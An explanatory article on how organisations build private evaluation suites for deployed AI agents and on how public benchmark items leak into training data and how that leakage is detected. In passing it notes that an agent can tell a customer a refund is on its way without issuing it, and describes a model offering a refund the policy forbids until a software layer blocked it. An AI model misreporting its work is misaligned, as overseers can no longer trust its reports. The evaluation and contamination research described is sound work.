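# Building evaluation suites for deployed AI systems from expert-written and live cases

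## What an evaluation suite is and why organisations build their own

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases, with a way of grading the results, that supports a stated claim about an AI system. The claim might be that a customer-service agent applies a shop's returns policy correctly, or that a new version of the agent is no worse than the old one. Developers usually compare AI models on public benchmarks, which are published sets of test items that anyone can run. An organisation that deploys an AI system needs to know how well the system does that organisation's tasks, by that organisation's standards. Public benchmark scores are a poor guide to this, so some organisations build private suites. They use cases written by experts who do the work professionally and cases drawn from their own records of past tickets, files and conversations.

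OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) separates "frontier evals", which its researchers use to measure models in many domains, from "contextual evals", which measure performance within one product or workflow. ("Eval" is short for "evaluation".) OpenAI adds that there is no settled method for contextual evals yet. Official guidance is also thin. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes from its scope how to build your own evaluations.

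Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent, a language model that can read order records and the returns policy, and can issue refunds. It handles 40,000 requests a month. About 90% (36,000) are routine, such as an unopened parcel returned within the allowed period. Another 9% (3,600) are disputed, as when the courier records a delivery and the customer denies it. The last 1% (400) show signs of fraud.

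### One refund request, from input to verdict

A customer of the invented retailer paid for a $60 kettle with a gift card. The kettle arrived cracked, and the customer wants the refund on a credit card. The retailer's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method.

Someone turns this request into a test by writing it up as a case, which consists of an input, the context the system needs, and the criteria for success. (Many sources call a case a "task".) The input is the customer's first message, and the context is the order record and the policy. The criteria are that $60 goes back to the gift card, once, after an identity check, and that the customer gets a clear explanation of why the credit card is not an option.

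The harness is the software that gives the system its cases, runs it, and records and grades the results. It starts with a clean copy of the retailer's database, so that earlier tests don't affect the result. Then it passes the customer's message to the agent. A second language model often plays the customer, so that it can answer the agent's questions. The agent asks for proof of identity, looks up the order, reads the policy, calls the refund tool and writes a closing message. Each attempt is called a run, or a "trial" in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An agent can act differently on the same input, so testers run each case several times.

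The harness keeps a transcript of every run, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and intermediate steps. Graders, which can be code, people or other models, then each judge some aspect of the result. In the kettle case, one code grader checks the database for exactly one refund of $60 to the gift card, and another searches the transcript for an identity check that came before the payment. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's answers, marks the closing message against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. If the retailer requires a run to pass every grader, a run that refunds the right amount to the gift card but skips the identity check fails. Anthropic's sample refund case has much the same parts, along with a $100 ceiling on the refund and a limit of ten turns.

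The database check matters because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" without having issued the refund. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. The graders need testing too, so the tester gives them a reference answer, which is a known good answer to the case. If they reject it, either the case or the graders are faulty.

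A suite is many such cases with their graders, and its result is usually a pass rate.

### The model and the system around it

That test covered the retailer's whole agent, which consists of a language model, the instructions the retailer wrote for it, the tools it can call and the data it can reach. Engineers call the software that ties these together a scaffold. Evaluating a deployed system means testing all of these parts together, in the form customers will use, whereas evaluating a model means comparing one trained network with another under some common set-up.

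An AI system can complete a task correctly even when its model makes a mistake. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which this happened, from τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. A customer returned a $989.70 tablet and asked for the refund on a Mastercard, although they had paid with a gift card. The benchmark's policy permits a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile. The model offered the Mastercard refund anyway. A separate layer of software intercepted the payment and sent back the reason, and the agent then completed the task correctly.

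Such effects vary in size but can be large. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. The model's developer also makes Claude Code, so some of the gap may reflect a good fit between model and product. Changes to the test setup can also affect scores. The research group Epoch AI runs models on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that upgrading the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

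*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) concludes that a claim about a deployment should state whether its evidence comes from the model alone, the system, or the system in use by people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that isolating the model is becoming impractical anyway, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings of their products.

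A test result for the invented retailer therefore applies to only one configuration. If the retailer swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or changes the refund tool, the old result is evidence about a system that no longer exists. A newer model is not always a safe replacement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that had to keep old models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflows. In a small survey of 27 AI product companies by Lu and colleagues, 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. A company with a private suite can address that doubt by running the same cases before and after an update.

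### Capability cases and regression cases

A suite can measure capability or catch regressions, and the pass rate means something different for each purpose. Capability cases test what the system cannot yet do reliably. Anthropic recommends that they start with a low pass rate, so that the team has room to improve. For the invented refund agent, these might be disputed deliveries in which the courier's photograph shows the wrong door. Regression cases are ones the system already passes, such as a refund request for an unopened parcel within the return period. The team reruns them to catch a loss of quality, and nearly all of them should pass every time.

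Averaging regression and capability cases together hides new failures, which are what the retailer most needs to know about. Suppose the invented suite has 80 regression cases and 20 capability cases, and the current agent passes all 80 regression cases and 5 capability cases, for a total of 85%. A new version passes 74 regression cases and 11 capability cases, so the total is still 85%. But six kinds of request that used to work may now be broken, and they could be among the most common the retailer gets.

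Once the agent handles the misdelivered parcels dependably, those cases can move to the regression set. A suite in which every case passes is saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that the suite no longer distinguishes a good system from a better one. It can still detect when something breaks.

### What public benchmarks are good for

A public benchmark, like a standardised exam, gives every system the same items. Outsiders can repeat the test, and the buyer doesn't have to pay for the questions to be written. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

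The best-supported use of public benchmarks is ranking models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt reviews the evidence in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In the 2010s, image-recognition models that did better on the benchmark ImageNet also tended to do better on other datasets. Researchers built a deliberately dissimilar collection of noisy web images, trained the main designs on it from scratch, and got the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A public score was therefore decent evidence of which model was better, but weak evidence of how often either would be right on other data. Hardt doubts that rankings are as reliable for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows what each one trained on, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared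 it better for the test.

The invented retailer could still reasonably use public scores to narrow twenty models to three or four. It would need other evidence to choose among those, or to decide whether any of them should issue refunds, because the public test's cases and standard of success may differ from the retailer's, and the test may have been in the models' training data.

Across the US economy, the tasks in public benchmarks differ widely from the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, onto a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet it supplies only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work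 is 70% digital and supplies 0.3%. They attribute the mismatch largely to benchmark builders favouring tasks that are easy to state and check. A software company may still find enough relevant cases in public benchmarks.

A retailer, unlike a law firm, can find a benchmark close to its business. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, simulates a shop with databases of users, products and orders, and its tasks include returns and exchanges. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that graders compare the final state of the database with a target state. But the tasks were meant to cover a good spread of difficulty, whereas nine in ten of the invented retailer's requests are routine and one in a hundred may be fraud. The rules also differ from shop to shop. If a retailer lets customers take refunds on any card, an agent that makes the Mastercard refund forbidden by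 τ²-bench's policy would pass the retailer's own test but fail τ²-bench.

A benchmark can also set a lower standard for success than real work does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. After METR scaled its results to allow for this, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated tests' pass rate.

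METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, which a human contributor would normally get, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, but more recent models have not closed the gap everywhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

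Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It makes memorisation possible, which is success on an item that depends on having seen that item or its answer in training. Buyers want capability, which is success that carries over to new cases of the same kind, but a published score does not separate the two. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some items. It compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, and has stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination might also cause errors in deployment, for example if a model learned τ²-bench's refund rule from the benchmark's items and applied it in a shop with a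 different rule.

### Suites beside other evidence

A private suite lets the retailer test a change before any customer uses it, but it gives false confidence if the cases do not resemble real requests. Monitoring the live system catches problems nobody thought to test for, but only after they have reached customers. In an A/B test, the retailer gives two versions to different groups of customers and compares the results, which requires enough traffic and often takes days or weeks. Complaints and ratings reveal unexpected problems, but few users send them, and they tend to concern severe problems. Many teams have managed without a suite. Of the 20 deployed or pilot agents that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews in 2025, 15 had no fixed set of test cases, and their teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five teams built their own sets, one from scratch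 with answers from experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

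## How public benchmarks leak into training data

Developers train a language model in stages, and test items can enter the training data at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen datasets. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Some leaks happen by accident because developers collect so much text, and others result from decisions about what to train on.

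### Copied files, original sources and worked solutions

Web crawlers that collect pretraining data can pick up a benchmark's published questions and answers. Copies can also end up in post-training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. Its reinforcement-learning dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies likely caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

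Removing a benchmark's files does not prevent leakage if its items came from material that was already public. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified pairs a bug report with the code change that fixed the bug, and both are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the problems come from only twelve popular projects, and that nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. Open training datasets such as The Stack include GitHub bug reports and code changes, so a developer could train on the benchmark's questions and answers without downloading the benchmark.

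Benchmark items also reach training data through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss them, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026). A write-up may change the wording of a problem but keep its structure, and it often explains the answer more fully than the benchmark does.

### Reworded items and the limits of filtering

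Developers try to remove test items before training, usually by matching sequences of words or characters. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for any run of 13 consecutive words that appeared in both a test item and a training document. This method works well on copied files but misses text that poses the same problem in other words.

Filters that search training data for word sequences from a benchmark can miss paraphrases and translations. For example, an invented public benchmark for shops might contain this item: "A customer who paid for a $60 kettle with a gift card wants the refund on a credit card." A training document might contain: "Someone bought a lamp with store credit and asks for the money back on their Visa." Under a policy that allows refunds only to the original payment method, both requests have the same answer, but they share no two consecutive words. A Spanish translation of the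 first would also get past the filter. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which paraphrases and translations got past such filters and still raised scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much these filters miss. They looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test item but so close in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. Then they had a language model judge which of the nearest matches to each test item were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems.

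They then ran seven filtering methods, some from published model releases, on the duplicates. The 13-word method removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. No single method removed more than about 6.5%, and all seven together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. Exact search can also miss contamination. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search program that tolerates differences in wording, lists 36 benchmark items that exact search had passed as clean. Several of them were classed as real contamination after manual checks.

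But many of the MBPP duplicates are ordinary programming material. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is a routine function that does the same job under another name. A model that learns from such examples is arguably just learning to program. Filtering more aggressively would remove a lot of this useful material, because most texts that resemble a test item in subject are not duplicates of it. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest training a small model to recognise duplicates and using it instead of a similarity threshold.

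### Fine-tuning data and deliberate training

Fine-tuning datasets often contain questions and answers in much the same form as a benchmark's. Developers also use language models to generate training examples, sometimes by rewording existing ones, so one leaked item can turn into many variants. Even without a leaked item, a model can learn a benchmark's format and typical problems from similar data. It is hard to say where this preparation becomes contamination, because a developer who wants a model to handle customer service will naturally train it on customer-service conversations, and some of them will look like test items.

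Reddy and Karmakar's list also includes deliberate training, in which a developer adds benchmark items to the data to get a better score. Outsiders may struggle to tell this from an accident, since the model may behave the same way in both cases. Others found the copies in Olmo 3's data only because its developers let them inspect the data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, a conclusion that would penalise its developers for being open.

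### What OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified found

Most commercial developers keep their training data private, but anyone with access to a model can try to get it to repeat what it has seen. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after noticing that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one problem, about Django, the benchmark's hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and the public release notes describe it. The model had apparently remembered the notes, which helped it pass a test that a programmer with only the description would probably have failed.

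OpenAI then built an automated probe to see how widespread the problem was. It gave GPT-5 each problem's ID, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get a target model to reproduce details of the problem, and could change its questions, the target's instructions and the opening words of the target's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new detail about the problem the reply contained, and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked every strong case to see whether GPT-5 had accidentally given the answer away. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

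The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and OpenAI published one strong example from each:

- GPT-5.2 received a problem ID and a fragment of the description. It produced the exact fix, including the method to change and the new condition that makes Django skip a database query.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received an ID and a short summary of a problem in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and method, and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word.
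- Gemini 3 Flash received only an ID. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

These replies are strong evidence of exposure, because a model could hardly guess such details, but they do not show where the models saw them. The lines Claude quoted were in Astropy's public code until the fix deleted them, so the model could have learned them from the project itself. Even Gemini's reply might not come from a copy of the benchmark, since each ID combines a project's name with the number of the code change on GitHub.

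The probe also does not measure how many points the exposure added to the models' scores. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected problems, and nobody can rerun these models without the exposure to compare scores. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure for the difference. It ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it now recommends, and found that contamination was rarer and milder and that no model reproduced a complete fix.

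### Experiments that leak test items on purpose

Researchers measure how exposure affects scores by training models that differ only in whether they saw the test items. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set. With up to ten copies, models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

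When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned mathematics. Scores also fell when the models chose tokens more randomly. Developers can set this randomness, and raising it from zero to a common level cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong token could make the model depart from the memorised text.

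These models are very small, and their training data included many copies of the test set. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model. They would make up about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens reportedly used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B.

Singh's LeakScale experiment tested larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had a unique key and four possible values. A private list set the correct value for each key, which could not be worked out from the task, so a model not trained on the list could only guess and would be right about 25% of the time. Singh fine-tuned pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model. The two adapters in each pair were trained on the answers to different halves of the tasks. The training data presented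 each answer in two formats, 32 times each.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Unlike in the MATH results, the gain remained after rewording, at 3.21 to 10.31 points. It was 2.80 to 5.60 points when Singh also changed the names of tables and data fields. The two findings are compatible because Singh's reworded tasks kept the original key, which was all the model needed to recall the answer, whereas the MATH models had to reproduce a whole solution from wording that no longer matched the original. Singh's result therefore suggests that rewording a test will not remove the effect of a leak if a distinctive name or number stays the same. It does not show how much ordinary web leakage adds to a score, and Singh did not train the models further to see whether the effect would fade.

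Leaked items can also raise scores on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. They also trained a contaminated version of each model, replacing 500 of the examples with four variants each of 125 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on those mysteries, and 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 that had no variants in the data. Deleting the leaked items from the benchmark would therefore not have removed the whole effect.

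It is less clear whether the models became better at solving mysteries in general. Olmo 3 did not improve on a second mystery benchmark, but it scored close to chance there, so the test had little power to detect an improvement. One of the other models improved modestly. Spiesberger and colleagues describe their dose of duplicates as realistic, but they took it from the rate they had estimated for MBPP, and they found no MuSR duplicates in the part of Olmo 3's data that they searched.

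### How much models forget

Benchmark questions that leak into training early may no longer affect a model's accuracy by the end. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and included some benchmark questions in the training data 4, 12 or as many as 144 times. They compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on others kept out of training. The table gives the results, in per cent, for models trained according to the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

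| Parameters | Not in training | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Seeing the benchmark questions four times raised the two larger models' scores by more than 15 points. But developers now train most models on far more text than the amount set by the Chinchilla rule, and the extra text weakens the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, seeing the questions 12 times no longer made a measurable difference. In another run, they inserted the questions early and then continued training on new text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it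 had never seen.

Removing the model's advantage on questions it had seen required new text, because repeating the same 100 million tokens removed only part of it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the main result, except that questions seen 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage. That advantage may only reflect differences between the groups of questions.

Bordt and colleagues found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Olmo family. They inserted the questions from four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained version, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of the gain, although about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks. The experiment was too expensive to run on the largest models, so they instead calculated how quickly the direct influence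 of old data fades under each model's training settings. They concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. Their small models forgot faster than this calculation predicted, so the true share may be higher. The estimate still offers little reassurance about items that appear late or throughout training, as those from a popular benchmark probably would.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) directly studied how the timing of exposure affects memorization. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. A single copy of a question could raise accuracy on three benchmarks when models were trained on 100 billion tokens, but models trained on 500 billion retained the questions less well. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the questions only in the first quarter of training did not retain them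 to the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter retained more than one that saw them throughout. In the same project, models trained on paraphrases of exam questions could not answer the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result on MuSR, perhaps because they planted their variants in a small fine-tuning dataset and repeated them ten times.

Test items that a model seems to have forgotten can still raise its scores after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two test sets near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then applied fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using data that contained no test items, and in most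 cases the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the clean ones. After fine-tuning, the advantage was limited to the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of what the models had learned from the test items was useful elsewhere. The researchers trained each version only once, and their error bars do not cover chance differences between training runs.

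Schaeffer and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned their MATH models on the benchmark's separate training problems. This helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but models trained on more copies became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because fine-tuning overwrote what they had memorised. The effects of leaks during post-training may last longer, since less training follows them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding test items to fine-tuning data raised scores by a further 8.82% on average across six benchmarks. Later reinforcement learning hid the signs that detection methods rely on, but did not erase what the models had learned from the items.

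None of these experiments used a model as large as the leading commercial ones. The largest model trained from scratch had 8 billion parameters, and the largest fine-tuned model had 31 billion. Larger models memorise from fewer exposures, but they also train on more text, which dilutes each exposure, and nobody has measured the net effect at commercial scale.

Developers' own estimates of the effect of contamination disagree. As Bordt and colleagues recount, the Llama 3 team estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another, while OpenAI found very little effect overall for GPT-4. Both teams relied on matching text, which would have missed most reworded items. Replies that OpenAI elicited from three commercial models in 2026 show that large models do not forget everything they saw in training, but when two models score a few points apart, a buyer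 cannot tell from the scores whether exposure to the benchmark explains the gap.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes deliberately planting a known set of test items in the training data. The developer can use the model's advantage on those items to estimate how much accidental leaks raised its score, then subtract that amount. The method has to be in place before training starts, so a company that buys access to a finished model cannot use it.

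## Telling memorised answers from capability

A model that answers a public test item correctly may have remembered the answer, worked it out, or done some of each. To separate these, one has to ask how the model would have done without seeing the item. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a definition built on that question. Applied to a test item x, it reads:

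memorisation of x = (expected score on x when x was in the training data) − (expected score on x when it was not)

The scores are averages over many training runs, because chance in training produces slightly different models even from the same data. If models trained on some data answer an item correctly 90% of the time, and models trained on the same data without the item do so 60% of the time, the memorisation is 0.3. The other 0.6 comes from everything else the models learned, and is the definition's closest measure of capability. But if a paraphrase of the item stays in the data, the models may do just as well without the original, and the difference will be near zero. Measuring the effect of a leak therefore requires removing both the item and its close variants.

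Applying the definition directly to a dataset of 50,000 items would take millions of training runs to get the chance error for each item below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang estimated the result with fewer runs by training each model on a random 70% of the data, then comparing the models trained with a given item to those trained without it. This let them use the same models for every item, though they still trained 2,000 models for ImageNet. The experiments that leaked test items on purpose make the same kind of comparison for groups of items. A company that buys access to a commercial model cannot make this comparison, because it has one finished model and no version trained without the test.

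Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence. Some look for signs that a model has seen an item, and others compare scores on items it may have seen with scores on items it cannot have seen. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

### Asking for the missing text

The simplest method is to give the model part of an item and check whether it can reproduce the rest. OpenAI used an elaborate version of this to probe SWE-bench Verified. For multiple-choice questions, testers can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. The models still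 guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

Predictable text can look like memorised text. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) checked whether models had memorised public tables that researchers use to test data cleaning, the task of finding and correcting errors in a table. They showed each model ten consecutive rows and asked for the next one. In a table of US hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly gave 47% of the values that had not appeared in the same column of the ten rows. After Yang and colleagues excluded values that simple rules could predict, such as a column's most common entry, the model got only 3 of the remaining 144 right.

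A leaked test item can also raise a model's score even if the model cannot recite it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. All four then scored higher on the English originals, and one rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Testing the models with English answer options hidden did not consistently reveal the leak.

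### Token probabilities

Training a model to predict the next token raises the probabilities it gives to the text in its training data. Several tests use this to guess whether a model has seen a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, Min-K% Prob. It averages the log probabilities of the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The assumption is that unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while seen text contains fewer. The test classifies the text as seen if the average is above a chosen threshold.

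Shi and colleagues tried the method on 394 old Wikipedia pages about events, which the models had probably seen, and 394 pages created after the start of 2023, which they could not have seen. Its average AUC was 0.72, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen old page as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen new one about 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

But the two groups of pages also differ in age, which may explain the result. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. This public dataset has its own held-out portion, so the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources and period. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. On Wikipedia pages, Min-K% scored 0.52 with the largest model.

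*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that when seen and unseen texts differ in date, a program can tell them apart without querying the model, by judging whether each text was written before or after 2023. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences between seen and unseen texts in all six datasets they examined. Some newer work still uses the Wikipedia pages, including *Gap-K%* (2026), which also uses a second dataset built from the Pile.

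Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the tests' poor results. Models see most training texts only about once, among an enormous number of others, and new text repeats a lot of old text. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia pages also appeared in the training data. Small edits to a seen text were enough to make the tests classify it as unseen. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% also tends to misclassify unseen text as seen when it is made up of common words, which would be a problem for plainly worded refund requests. Many commercial models also don't give users the probabilities that the tests need.

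*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes the more basic objection that measuring how often a test raises a false alarm requires results from models that have not seen the text. Those results are the second term in Feldman and Zhang's definition, and outsiders don't have them.

### The published order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to control false alarms without an unexposed model. The order of items in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other.

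The test divides the file into blocks of consecutive items (50 blocks in the main experiments). For each block, it compares the log probability the model assigns to the items in their published order with the average over random shuffles of the same items. A t-test then checks whether the published order tends to have the higher log probability. If the published order is arbitrary, the false-alarm rate is close to the level the tester chooses, such as 5%.

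To see what the test could detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect some sets when they appeared two to four times. It found little sign of contamination in five existing open models, apart from a borderline result for Mistral 7B on one benchmark. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, and found evidence that their training data included several multilingual benchmarks.

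The test does not work on a benchmark whose items follow a meaningful order, such as from easy to hard. It needs token probabilities, and it misses items that leaked separately, such as through blog posts. A positive result is evidence that the model was exposed to the benchmark, but it does not show how many points the model gained.

### Altered items

Another way to measure how memorisation affects scores is to reword each public item without changing the facts or the answer, then compare accuracy on the original and reworded versions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) did this for 200 school arithmetic problems from the benchmark GSM8K and 200 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, with two new wordings of each. Across the audit and its reruns, five open models scored between 4 points lower and 4.5 points higher on the originals than on the rewordings, and none of the differences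 was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Rewording can itself make an item harder. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no known exposure scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of one benchmark than on the originals. To correct for this effect, Opoku and Banahene also wrote control items that had never been public, reworded them in the same way, and measured how much the rewording alone changed each model's score. The control sets had only 40 to 60 items, so the correction was imprecise. In simulations, their full decision rule detected a 10-point advantage from exposure in only 5% to 11% of audits.

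A second experiment found a more serious weakness. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 of the public arithmetic problems. Compared with unleaked problems, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An auditor who compared originals with paraphrases would therefore have found an advantage of only 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such an audit misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. On the science questions, a leak that raised accuracy by 49 points produced no visible advantage, because the reworded questions kept the original answer options. These were deliberate, concentrated leaks into small models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. But finding no difference after rewording is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the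 test questions.

A stricter alteration changes a fact that determines the answer. In the invented kettle case, the tester could rewrite the policy to allow refunds on any card in the customer's name. A model that repeated the memorised answer would then refuse a refund it should make. The altered case has to be about as hard as the original, or the comparison will reflect the difference in difficulty.

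### New items and fresh sets

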